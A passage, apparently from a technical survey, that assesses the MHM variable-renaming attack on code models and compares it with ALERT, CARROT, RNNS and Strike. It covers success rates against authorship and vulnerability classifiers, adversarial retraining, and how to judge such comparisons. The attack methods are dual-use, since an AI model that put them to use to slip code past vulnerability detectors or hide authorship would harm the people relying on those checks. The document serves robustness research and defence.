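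Wen and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They ran MHM with ALERT-style names and a cap of 100 iterations on both tasks, against the same three pretrained models. The third, CodeT5, is newer than the other two. They used the Code Jam set for authorship and Java solutions to 250 problems for functionality.

| Victim model | Authorship | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 23.85% (26 of 109) | 34.92% |
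| GraphCodeBERT | 28.28% (28 of 99) | 25.57% |
| CodeT5 | 58.25% (60 of 103) | 56.25% |
| Average | 36.80% | 38.92% |

The program counts are again inferred, here from the models' accuracies on the 132 test files. On average, success rates on the two tasks differ by only two points. The languages still differ, but most of the gap between the older results probably comes from the set-ups rather than the tasks. The authorship rates are also close to those for MHM-NS in 2022, with a difference of five programs on CodeBERT.

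MHM's success rate on authorship attribution is about twice as high against CodeT5 as against the other models. A success rate for MHM on this task would therefore mean little without the name of the victim model, even if every study used the same list of replacement names.

### Later runs with less restricted names

The closest test to the original attack is another part of the same benchmark, in which Wen and colleagues let MHM use random strings such as `IXSfZ`. This test drops the requirement that a name fit the code, but it still differs from the attack of Zhang and colleagues, which used real names from other programs. MHM's average success rate on authorship attribution rose from 36.80% to 50.36%, over about 100 programs for each of the three models.

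The researchers call the benchmark's third list code-based. It contains up to 90 names per variable, ranked by how little each one changes the model's vector for the whole program. The table gives average success rates on authorship attribution for MHM and three other search methods.

| Names | MHM | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-style | 36.80% | 52.07% | 59.65% | not tested |
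| Code-based | 38.00% | 62.83% | 68.34% | not tested |
| Random strings | 50.36% | 50.61% | 63.59% | 36.23% |

MHM does much worse than greedy search with the two lists of plausible names but matches it when the names are random strings. One possible reason is that MHM picks variables at random and can return to the same one. If the names come from a short fixed list, it then mostly retries names that have already failed, but with random strings it can try new names each time. Greedy search works through each variable once, so a short list limits it less.

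Random strings aren't associated with any author, so they can't steer the classifier toward someone else as a name another author often uses might. Their success suggests that removing the original name is often enough to cause a misattribution. However, a string like `IXSfZ` is itself unusual, which may also affect the result.

The gain in success comes with less plausible names. Three experienced developers looked at samples from the authorship task and marked 97% to 100% of the random strings as abnormal, compared with 6% to 10% of the ALERT-style names and 21% to 35% of the code-based ones. The sample had only three programs for each search method.

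The average query counts published in this benchmark are almost certainly 100 times too large, perhaps because someone formatted them as percentages. The published average for MHM on CodeBERT is 224,206.42 queries per program, but 100 iterations with 30 names each allow only about 3,000. Multiplying that average by 109 programs gives 24,438,500, a multiple of 100, and the totals for the other seven search methods on CodeBERT are also multiples of 100. The corrected averages for MHM with ALERT-style names are about 2,242 queries on CodeBERT, 2,187 on GraphCodeBERT and 1,499 on CodeT5, compared with 462, 422 and 283 for greedy search.

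Under the same correction, random search with random strings succeeded on 23.85% of programs against CodeBERT, using about 15 queries per program. MHM with ALERT-style names had the same success rate against CodeBERT but used about 150 times as many queries. When both methods used random strings, MHM averaged a higher success rate over the three models, 50.36% compared with 36.23%, but used about 34 times as many queries.

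With ALERT-style names, MHM succeeds on fewer programs than greedy search in authorship attribution, so it must also fool the model on fewer programs that the other method misses. Wen and colleagues' statement that MHM fools models on more such programs therefore cannot be right for this case. In their tests of combined attacks, adding MHM to the genetic algorithm raised the average success rate only from 59.65% to 60.61%, which also counts against the statement.

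Nguyen and colleagues did not run MHM, but they did test CARROT's random renaming attack on the models that the ALERT researchers had released. It succeeded on 48.5% of programs with CodeBERT and 59.8% with GraphCodeBERT. ALERT, which they reran, reached 33.7% and 61.5%. Random renaming did much better than MHM-NS had done on both models, with a simpler search. The query limits differed, but the result makes it likely that the list of names reduced MHM-NS's success rate.

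### What renaming leaves of an author's style

These two Python programs read several lines of numbers and print the sum of each line:

```python
T = int(input())
for case in range(1, T + 1):
    nums = list(map(int, input().split()))
    print("Case #%d: %d" % (case, sum(nums)))
```

```python
import sys
lines = sys.stdin.read().split('\n')
t = 0
while t < int(lines[0]):
    t += 1
    total = 0
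    for w in lines[t].split():
        total += int(w)
    print('Case #{}: {}'.format(t, total))
```

MHM could rename `T`, `case` and `nums` in the first program, but it could not change the `for` loop, the use of `map` and `sum`, the double quotes or the older `%` formatting, all of which distinguish the first author from the second. An authorship classifier that has learned these habits can still recognize the author after MHM renames every variable.

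Layout is the easiest of these habits to remove. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck trained a classifier only on layout, such as indentation and bracket placement, in C++ programs by 204 Code Jam authors. It identified 27.5% of the authors, compared with 0.5% for a random guess. After an automatic formatter tidied the code, the classifier identified 4.5%.

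Control structure and library use are harder to disguise. The main attack in the same 2019 paper leaves layout alone and uses 36 kinds of rewrites that preserve a program's behavior, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or replacing C++ output commands with C's `printf`. It tries sequences of rewrites and uses the classifier's scores to decide which to pursue. The attack succeeded on 99% of programs against both an LSTM and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Before the attack, their accuracy was 88.4% and 90.4%.

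Quiring and colleagues also made one author's programs pass for another's, and counted which rewrites they used to do it.

| Kind of rewrite | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Names, constants and type definitions | 38.42% | 48.04% |
| Library calls | 29.90% | 19.60% |
| Declarations | 14.11% | 17.88% |
| Control structure | 8.43% | 9.72% |
| Other | 9.15% | 4.76% |

More than half of the rewrites were therefore of kinds that MHM can't make. The shares don't show how well an attack could do by changing names alone, because nothing limited the search to those changes. Names mattered more to the LSTM, whose features came only from the words and symbols in the code, than to the random forest, which also used the syntax tree.

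Pretrained models are also sensitive to code structure. Nguyen and colleagues kept every existing name and inserted code that never runs, built from patterns that the victim model associates with particular authors. This made CodeBERT misclassify 61.2% of programs and GraphCodeBERT 84.1%, more than either renaming attack in their study. On CodeBERT, 98.7% of the successful attacks included the same control-flow pattern.

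Part of that success may come from the insertions pushing some of the author's own code out of CodeBERT's input. The insertions averaged 90 tokens, or 13.6% of a program, which implies that a typical program had more than 600 tokens and exceeded the model's limit. The inserted code also contains names, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure.

Dipongkor and colleagues examined which tokens seven language models rely on when attributing code to its author, by estimating each token's contribution to the answer. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT relied fairly evenly on many of the 14 token types. UniXcoder depended more on identifiers, and Code Llama on keywords. An attack that only renames variables should therefore work better against UniXcoder than against CodeBERT, other things being equal.

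The edits that misled these models most were removing comments or unused code, adding print statements, modifying functions and altering control flow. The researchers attribute this to the number of tokens these edits change. Token count can't be the whole explanation, because in the CodeBERT experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, ALERT's renaming changed 152 tokens on average, while their more successful attack inserted 90.

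MHM is also limited to hiding an author, because its target distribution does not depend on which other author the classifier names. To make the classifier name a particular author t, an attacker would have to replace the weight 1 − C(x)[y] with C(x)[t], and would benefit from taking candidate names from t's own programs. Quiring and colleagues' attack on the LSTM passed off programs as the target author's in 81.3% of attempts when it had two files by that author, and in 69.1% without them.

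## Retraining a classifier on the attack's output

The programs that MHM produces can also serve as training data. Each renamed program keeps its correct label, so a developer can add it to the training set and retrain the classifier, which is called adversarial training. Some studies test the retrained classifier by attacking it again. Others check only whether the old adversarial examples still fool it, which is a much easier test to pass.

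### Retraining on MHM's own examples

Zhang and colleagues ran MHM on programs from the training set until they had 2,000 adversarial examples. They added these to the 38,924 original training programs, making the set about 5% larger. They then trained an LSTM and an ASTNN from scratch, with the same settings as before, and attacked both with MHM.

| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | MHM's success rate |
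|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original | 92.9% | 0.23 | 71.3% |
| LSTM, retrained | 94.0% | 0.20 | 46.4% |
| ASTNN, original | 98.2% | 0.061 | 92.1% |
| ASTNN, retrained | 98.1% | 0.057 | 54.7% |

The drops of 25 and 37 points are far larger than the sampling error. If the attacked programs were typical, retraining raised the share of test programs classified correctly after an attack from 26.7% to 50.4% for the LSTM, and from 7.8% to 44.4% for ASTNN. Both retrained models resist the attack much better than the originals, but they still fail on about half of all programs under MHM.

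The accuracy changes are small. On 9,718 test programs, the LSTM got about 107 more right and ASTNN about 10 fewer. The LSTM's gain may not come entirely from the added programs, because a network's accuracy can vary with its random starting values and the paper reports only one result for each model.

A lower success rate can also mean that the attack needs more time. Suppose that the attack has the same chance of succeeding on every program in each iteration. The LSTM's drop from 71.3% to 46.4% then corresponds to halving that chance, and an attacker could recover the 71.3% rate by doubling the iteration cap (1 − 0.536² = 0.713). For ASTNN, the cap would have to be about 3.2 times as high. Real programs vary, and some may have no renaming that works, so recovering the old success rate would probably take more iterations than these estimates. Running the attack on the retrained models with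 several different caps would show how much of the improvement is only delay.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of added examples from 1,000 to 3,000. Beyond a certain point, adding more made the models harder to attack but tended to make them less accurate on ordinary programs. They suggest 2,000 as a reasonable compromise. They don't say whether they used the test set to choose this number. If they did, the accuracy figures for 2,000 examples may be slightly too high.

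According to the paper, the added programs break the link between names and categories, so a name like `sushu` no longer helps the model. "Weaken" would be more accurate than "break", because the training set has about 374 programs per category and 2,000 examples add only about 19 to each. Most programs that use a revealing name still have the matching label, so the model can still gain by relying on the name.

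Zhang and colleagues also did not train a control model on 2,000 programs with randomly chosen new names, so we can't tell from their results whether it matters that the old model had misclassified the added programs.

### Periodic retraining with CARROT

MHM's adversarial examples target the original model, so they can become less useful as the new model learns. CARROT instead periodically generates new examples against the current model and retrains on them. In *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, this raised robustness to 5.3 times its original level on average, a gain 1.7 times as large as that from training on MHM's examples.

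CARROT measures robustness by the share of programs that survive all its attacks, so measuring a retrained model's robustness requires running new attacks on it. Robustness can remain low even after a large relative increase if it started very low. Only 1.4% of functionality programs survived with the original LSTM, and 5.3 times that would be 7.4%.

The measure also favors CARROT's own training method, because it tests models with the same attacks that produced CARROT's training examples. These attacks include gradient-based renaming and statement insertion, which a model trained on MHM's examples wasn't trained on. The factor of 1.7 therefore doesn't show which model would do better against MHM.

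### Testing on stored examples

The ALERT researchers attacked the training set with ALERT instead of MHM. For each eligible program, they kept the first altered version that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that lowered its confidence most. Adding these versions could nearly double the size of the training set. The researchers then fine-tuned the existing victim model further on the enlarged set.

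*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* tests the retrained models on adversarial examples saved from its earlier attacks on the original models. It does not attack the retrained models themselves. The original models misclassified all of these examples by definition, so their accuracy on them was 0%. The table gives the paper's reported accuracy for the retrained models.

| Task | Retrained model | Stored MHM-NS examples | Stored ALERT examples |
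|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 63.89% | 87.36% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 98.72% | 96.21% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 80.46% | 88.11% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 80.81% | 89.04% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 59.33% | 87.31% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 48.28% | 91.70% |

These numbers look much better than those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two are not comparable, because these come from testing the retrained model on stored examples. Each stored example contains one particular set of new names. If the model classifies it correctly, those names no longer fool it, but a new attack can search for others that might.

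The difference can be large. Suppose that each program has 20 new names that fool the original model, and that retraining fixes each of them independently with a probability of 90%. The retrained model will then get 90% of the stored examples right. But a new attack that tries all 20 names will succeed on about 88% of the programs, because the chance that at least one name still works is 1 − 0.9²⁰. Names that fool only the retrained model could raise this figure further.

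Stored examples are also easy for a retrained model to classify correctly, because an attack typically stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the program close to the decision boundary. In the logged run, CodeBERT's confidence ended at 0.479 under ALERT and 0.492 under MHM-NS, and a retrained model needs only slightly more than 0.5 to get both right. Further fine-tuning without adversarial examples might produce that change, but the ALERT study did not test this.

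Vulnerability detection and clone detection have two possible answers, so random guessing would get half of the stored examples right. GraphCodeBERT's 48.28% on clone detection is no better than that. The authorship results are harder to get by luck, because a random guess among 66 authors would almost always be wrong.

The gap between the two models' authorship figures for MHM-NS is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear how many examples were used. Based on the success rates in the same paper, MHM-NS produced 21 adversarial examples against CodeBERT and 35 against GraphCodeBERT. But an accuracy of 63.89% requires at least 36 examples, and 98.72% requires at least 78. The researchers may have used a larger set or averaged several runs.

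### Whether the protection carries over to other attacks

In five of the six rows above, retraining on ALERT's examples worked better against ALERT's stored examples than against MHM-NS's. Both attacks draw from the same candidate names, so a different search method can be enough to reduce the benefit.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) made a broader comparison of three attacks, CARROT, ALERT and its own CODA. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples from each attack and tested them on examples from all three. Models fine-tuned on CODA's examples corrected 73.95% of the mistakes CODA had found, 65.67% of those from ALERT and 62.19% of those from CARROT. Much of the benefit carried over to the other attacks, but it was greatest for the attack that supplied the training data. The researchers point out that training and test examples from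 the same attack may be unusually similar, which would make the test easier.

Nguyen and colleagues also used stored examples to test models retrained on the output of ALERT, CARROT and their own code-insertion attack. Retraining on their own attack's examples improved the models about as much as retraining on ALERT's, and more than retraining on CARROT's. For authorship attribution and vulnerability detection, examples from CARROT and from their own attack remained hard to defend against.

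Neither study included MHM, and Zhang and colleagues attacked their retrained models only with MHM. Their results show resistance to the attack that supplied the training examples, but don't show how the models would respond to a gradient-based search or inserted code.

### Training without the attack's output

A classifier can also become more resistant to MHM without training on adversarial programs. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, proposed a method called SPACE, which alters the vectors that represent names instead of the names themselves. It trains the model's parameters θ to minimize

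E[max L(f_θ(e(x) + δ), y)], with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where e(x) contains the program's vectors, δ is a small change to them, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. In each training step, SPACE uses gradients to look for the change that harms the model most, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It changes only the vectors of identifiers and makes the same change wherever an identifier occurs, much as a renaming would.

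Li and colleagues ran new attacks on models trained in several ways, using GraphCodeBERT and the vulnerability data from the ALERT study. MHM succeeded on 44.32% of programs after SPACE training, compared with 55.17% for the ordinary model. They probably copied the second figure from the ALERT paper, since it matches that paper's MHM-NS result to two decimal places even though the two ordinary models differ in accuracy. If so, the comparison involves two separately trained models.

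A safer comparison is with another model from the same study, which was trained on rewritten copies of the programs. The copies behaved like the originals, but no attack had selected them. MHM succeeded on 56.24% of programs with this model, 12 percentage points more than with SPACE and slightly more than with the ordinary model. Adding altered programs did not reduce MHM's success rate here, while the 2,000 examples selected by MHM had a large effect in the 2020 experiment. This suggests that the choice of examples matters, although the two experiments also used different models, tasks and candidate names.

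Du, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested MHM on a much larger model. Their system, VulLLM, fine-tunes a language model to detect vulnerabilities, find the lines responsible and explain the cause. In the detection data, they replaced 10% of the identifiers with random ones from the dataset. They attacked the version built on CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters and compared it with UniXcoder, a pretrained model with 126 million parameters that had the best average score among their baselines.

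The table gives the average F1 score on two datasets, DiverseVul and ReVeal. WIR-Random is another renaming attack, which ranks identifiers by importance and then tries random replacements.

| Attack | UniXcoder | VulLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.42 | 67.76 |
| MHM | 22.73 | 36.64 |
| WIR-Random | 3.30 | 21.08 |
| Inserted code that has no effect | 34.86 | 44.63 |

MHM lowered UniXcoder's score by 64% and VulLLM's by 46%. Under the attack, VulLLM scored 33.22 on DiverseVul and UniXcoder scored 24.97. The gap was larger on ReVeal, which neither model had trained on, with VulLLM scoring 40.06 and UniXcoder 20.48.

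VulLLM resists MHM better than UniXcoder does, but it is still far from reliable. Half of the functions in each test set are vulnerable, so a program that labels everything "vulnerable" would have an F1 score of 66.7 with or without renaming. VulLLM barely exceeds that score without an attack and falls well below it under MHM.

The test also doesn't show whether VulLLM's resistance comes from the random renaming, the two extra tasks or the size of the model. Du and colleagues removed the random renaming and the extra tasks in separate experiments, but measured the effect only on unaltered programs, where removing the random renaming lowered the average F1 score from 66.54 to 64.56. Attacking those reduced versions with MHM would show whether random renaming helps the model resist the attack.

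WIR-Random did more damage than MHM to both models, the reverse of their ranking in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*. A developer who tested VulLLM only with MHM would therefore have overestimated its resistance to renaming.

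## Why the attack became the usual baseline, and how to read a comparison with it

Researchers who propose a new renaming attack need an older one to compare it with. From 2022, they often chose MHM. More recent studies tend to use ALERT, which beat MHM in a test where MHM couldn't use its own candidate names.

### Why researchers chose MHM

MHM had little competition at first. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* lists twelve attacks by year of publication, and MHM is the earliest black-box attack among them. Its code was also public. Only four of the eight black-box attacks considered for that study could be directly reproduced, and MHM was one of them.

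In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, the ALERT researchers explain that they chose MHM as a baseline because they wanted a black-box attack. Companies usually run their models on remote servers, where an attacker can't compute gradients. MHM "does not require gradient information and also uses fine-grained model outputs", meaning the classifier's confidence as well as its label. MHM also keeps programs valid, unlike the genetic algorithm that Zhang and colleagues had compared it with, so its success rate needs little correction for broken programs.

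The researchers' other reason was that MHM's success rates were about ten times as high as those of other black-box attacks. The evidence for this is weak. Their example is an attack by Pour and colleagues that lowered code2vec's performance at naming methods by 2.05 percentage points, but MHM's rates come from different models and a different task. The researchers also cite a study by Rabin and colleagues in which a model changed its predictions on 33.39% of transformed programs, which is about half of MHM's 71.3% against the LSTM.

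Zhang and colleagues' code could rename identifiers only in C. The ALERT researchers extended it to Python and Java, which made MHM easy to reuse on the common datasets. A year later, *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, which introduced RNNS, reported results for MHM in all three languages.

### How ALERT searches

ALERT starts with a greedy stage, which takes the variables in order of importance and keeps the best new name for each. If that doesn't change the label, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which stores each renamed version of the program as a list of old names and their replacements. It starts with one version for each variable, renaming only that variable to its best name from the greedy stage. It creates new versions by joining the first part of one list to the rest of another (70% of the time) or by changing one randomly chosen name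 (30%). After each round it keeps the versions with the lowest confidence. The genetic stage can drop a renaming that the greedy stage accepted too early.

### What ALERT's win over MHM shows

The ALERT researchers ran MHM on ALERT's own candidate names, a version they call MHM-NS. Both attacks chose from the same names, so the comparison isolates the search method. ALERT beat MHM-NS on all six combinations of model and task, by an average of 14.07 percentage points against CodeBERT and 18.56 against GraphCodeBERT. Its greedy stage alone beat MHM-NS by 9.31 and 11.94 points, about two thirds of the lead. ALERT also made about half as many queries, so a larger query budget can't explain its lead.

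Whether the test was fair to MHM depends on whether the new names have to look natural. If they do, successes with strange names are worth little, and giving both attacks the same natural names makes sense. If the names only have to be valid, the restriction removes most of the names MHM would normally choose from, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original attack would do.

Two later studies ran MHM with a less restricted list. The table gives unweighted averages of the published success rates for classification tasks only.

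| Study | MHM's candidate names | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* | ALERT's names | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* | 1,500 names from a fixed dictionary | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* | Random names | 41.5% | 9.4% |

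With the larger lists, MHM beat ALERT on 10 of the 18 victim models in the RNNS study and on all six combinations in the last row. The last study also included attacks on models that summarize code, which counted as successful if the new summary shared no four-word sequence with the reference. With that task included, MHM's success rate averaged 57.83% and ALERT's 20.32%. MHM made fewer queries than ALERT on average in both studies.

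The tasks and models differ between the rows, so the averages alone can't show that the names caused the change. The Code Jam authorship data is better evidence. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT barely changed between the first two studies, from 35.78% to 34.98%, while MHM's rose from 19.27% to 64.70%. GraphCodeBERT shows the same pattern. The RNNS researchers don't state MHM's iteration cap, so part of the rise could come from a different budget. But MHM averaged only 775 queries per program against CodeBERT, far below the 3,000 that the ALERT researchers allowed.

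The RNNS researchers also tested their attack without its limits on the similarity and length of new names. Its success rate on authorship with CodeBERT rose from 73.39% to 91.74%, and it needed fewer than half as many queries. The search was the same in both runs, so the gain must come from the larger choice of names.

In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, MHM and WIR-Random, which also picks names at random, had the highest average success rates, but their programs resembled the originals least. The researchers suggest that randomly chosen names may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the model more likely to make mistakes. In one Java program from the RNNS study, RNNS succeeded by renaming `b` to `h`, while MHM renamed almost every variable.

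ALERT therefore has the better search when both attacks must use natural names. The results don't support the broader claim that ALERT outperforms MHM.

### Who has used MHM as a baseline

The studies that ran MHM gave it very different settings:

| Year | Study | Victim models | MHM's names and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | ALERT's names, 100 iterations of 30 |
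| 2022 | *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* | Seven models, including an LSTM, ASTNN and CodeBERT | 50 iterations of 40 names, or 20 of 10 |
| 2023 | *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 1,500 dictionary names, no stated iteration cap |
| 2023 | *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, PLBART | Random names, 100 iterations of 30 |
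| 2025 | Wen and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | Three lists, including ALERT-style names and random strings, 100 iterations |

The researchers who attacked CodeGPT and PLBART, two more pretrained models of code, credit the setting of 100 iterations and 30 names to Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues' paper gives no standard number of iterations. The ALERT researchers chose 100 after a small trial of their own, to keep their experiment manageable, and that number now looks like part of the original method.

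Other researchers have used MHM to test defences. Li and colleagues used it on GraphCodeBERT in 2022, and Du and colleagues used it in 2024 on VulLLM, a vulnerability detector built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. MHM has an advantage with models of this kind because it can take its names from any list. In 2025, Dipongkor and colleagues could not apply ALERT to Code Llama or DeepSeek-Coder, because neither model had been trained on the fill-in-the-blank task that ALERT uses to generate names. MHM still needs the model's confidence in the correct label, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

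Dipongkor and colleagues also used GPT-4 to suggest new names. On the five models where they could run both methods, the attack succeeded 21% of the time on average with GPT-4's names and 72% with ALERT's. A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better renaming attack, since its names may be sensible without misleading the classifier.

From 2023, several studies compared new attacks with ALERT or CARROT and left MHM out. Nguyen and colleagues compared their code-insertion attack with both, and the CODA researchers did the same with theirs. In *HogVul*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) introduced an attack on vulnerability detectors that alternates between renaming variables and rewriting control structures. They chose ALERT to represent renaming because it was well known, publicly available and already tested on the same kinds of models by its developers and others. *Towards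 Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) compared its attack, Strike, with ALERT and three newer attacks. Both 2026 papers describe MHM as earlier work but leave it out of their experiments.

New attacks are therefore no longer usually compared with MHM, though Wen and colleagues still ran it in 2025. This change matters because ALERT has consistently beaten MHM only when both used ALERT's replacement names, so an attack that beats ALERT may not beat MHM.

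BeamAttack shows where that reasoning goes wrong. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* introduced it as an improvement on ALERT. BeamAttack groups identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in, such as `for` or `if`, and keeps several promising versions of the program at once. The researchers compared it only with ALERT, on the grounds that both choose names to fit the context. Yet they had already run MHM on the same models and data:

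| Task | Victim model | ALERT | BeamAttack | MHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 14.48% | 22.43% | 47.13% |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 9.10% | 13.14% | 45.89% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 4.23% | 5.04% | 57.12% |
| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 17.28% | 19.17% | 25.09% |

BeamAttack beat ALERT in all four cases and lost to MHM in all four. It is still the better choice for someone who needs natural names. But a tester who used it to estimate how often renaming can fool CodeBERT on vulnerability detection would get 5% instead of 57%.

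Descriptions of MHM in other papers also need checking. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) gives MHM's success rates as 46.4% against the LSTM and 54.7% against ASTNN, but those are the rates after retraining. The original rates were 71.3% and 92.1%. Yang and colleagues write that MHM renames identifiers by semantic similarity, although it draws names without considering their meaning. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) presents MHM and DAMP as ways of generating "poisoned" samples. Poisoning usually means tampering with training data, while both attacks were designed to fool an already trained model.

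### What to check when a paper claims to outperform MHM

A higher success rate than MHM can come from a better search, but also from a longer list of names, a larger budget or a different way of counting. Seven questions help to tell these apart:

1. Which names did each attack use? RNNS beat MHM on all 18 victim models, but it chose from a large collection of names in real code, while MHM had 1,500 dictionary names. The result is about the two attacks as a whole and can't show which search is better.
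2. How many iterations did MHM have, and how many names per iteration? A cap of 100 iterations can mean 100 queries or 3,000. It is best to compare success rates at several equal budgets, as Yang and colleagues did for HogVul with 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 queries.
3. Which acceptance rule did the code follow? The log of MHM-NS suggests a fixed threshold in place of the published random draw, and possibly a fault in how it picked names. A paper that reuses this code may be comparing its attack with a weaker version of MHM.
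4. Which programs are in the denominator? CodeBERT classified 63.76% of the vulnerability test functions correctly, and MHM-NS fooled it on 35.66% of the eligible ones. If all 2,732 functions counted and the ones that CodeBERT already got wrong were successes, the same attack would score about 59%. If they were failures, it would score about 23%.
5. Do the altered programs compile and behave as before? Parsing alone doesn't settle this. Asgari and colleagues recommend that researchers report the share of altered programs that compile.
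6. Did the researchers try random renaming with the same names and number of queries? Random renaming achieved more than three quarters of MHM's effect in the CARROT experiments, so a win over MHM may be a small gain over chance. *NameTrap* includes this kind of control. Against the coding agent Codex, its chosen names succeeded 24.7% of the time, random names 7.1% and neutral names 3.9%.
7. Did the researchers repeat the runs? MHM makes random choices, so two runs on the same programs can give different success rates. Yang and colleagues ran each attack ten times on each model.

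Success rates for the same attack can differ widely between studies, which repeating a run in one laboratory won't reveal. Three studies ran ALERT against CodeBERT on the same filtered set of clone-detection data, with 4,000 test pairs. Two reported success rates of 27.79% and 28.67%, and the third reported 14.48%. With so many pairs, chance can't explain a gap of that size. The studies must have differed in the trained model, the settings or the code. A new attack could look about twice as good if its developers compared it with the lowest figure instead of one of the other two.

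### The checks applied to Strike

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* bases its claims on a comparison of its attack, Strike, with ALERT instead of MHM, but the same questions apply. On clone detection, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, Strike succeeded on 35.50% of programs and ALERT on 17.85%. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, the rates were 98.88% for Strike and 50.49% for ALERT.

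The two attacks chose from different sets of names. Strike samples 256 programs from the dataset, keeps the 32 that least resemble the program under attack, and collects their identifiers. For each variable or function, it then tries the 30 collected names whose vectors are closest to the original name's. ALERT generates its names with a pretrained model and can't rename functions. Before renaming, Strike also uses a language model to insert statements that have no effect, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. Its lead over ALERT therefore doesn't show that it searches for names better.

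The researchers ran ALERT with its default settings and did not give the attacks equal budgets. They measured queries and running time, and found that ALERT was the most efficient of the three attacks they tested on vulnerability detection. Strike's query count covers only requests to the victim model, but its running time also includes requests to the language model that writes the new code. Strike's acceptance rule is deterministic, so it involves no random draw.

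Strike's denominator is every test function that CodeBERT classified correctly. Strike attacked CodeBERT on 905 vulnerable and 837 harmless functions, and the total of 1,742 is 63.76% of the 2,732 test functions, which matches CodeBERT's accuracy. If Strike used the same denominator for ALERT, any function without a local variable counted as a failure for ALERT, whereas the ALERT paper had left such functions out.

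It is less clear which functions these were. The paper names the data as Juliet, a collection of C programs for testing security tools. But the sizes of the training and test sets and CodeBERT's accuracy are identical to those the ALERT researchers reported for functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, so either the name or the figures are probably wrong. This affects the evidence that the altered code still works, because the researchers ran programs only from part of Juliet. For the other tasks they relied on static checks, similarity scores and human judgement, which they say don't prove equivalence. Rewriting loops with a language model is more likely to change a program's behavior than renaming is.

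None of the rival attacks was random renaming. The researchers ran each experiment three times and used a paired test corrected for multiple comparisons. Strike's lead over the strongest rival was statistically significant in all nine combinations of task and model.

The results support the claim that Strike, as a complete system, fools these models more often than ALERT does with its default settings, but they don't show that it would beat MHM. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, MHM with random names succeeded on 47.13% of clone-detection programs with CodeBERT and 43.90% with CodeGPT. Strike averaged 35.50% on a dataset of the same size, and each model's scores before the attack were nearly the same in both studies. This comparison isn't fair either, because MHM's names were less natural and the studies were separate. Running MHM alongside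 Strike, once with Strike's names and once with MHM's own, would settle whether Strike beats MHM.
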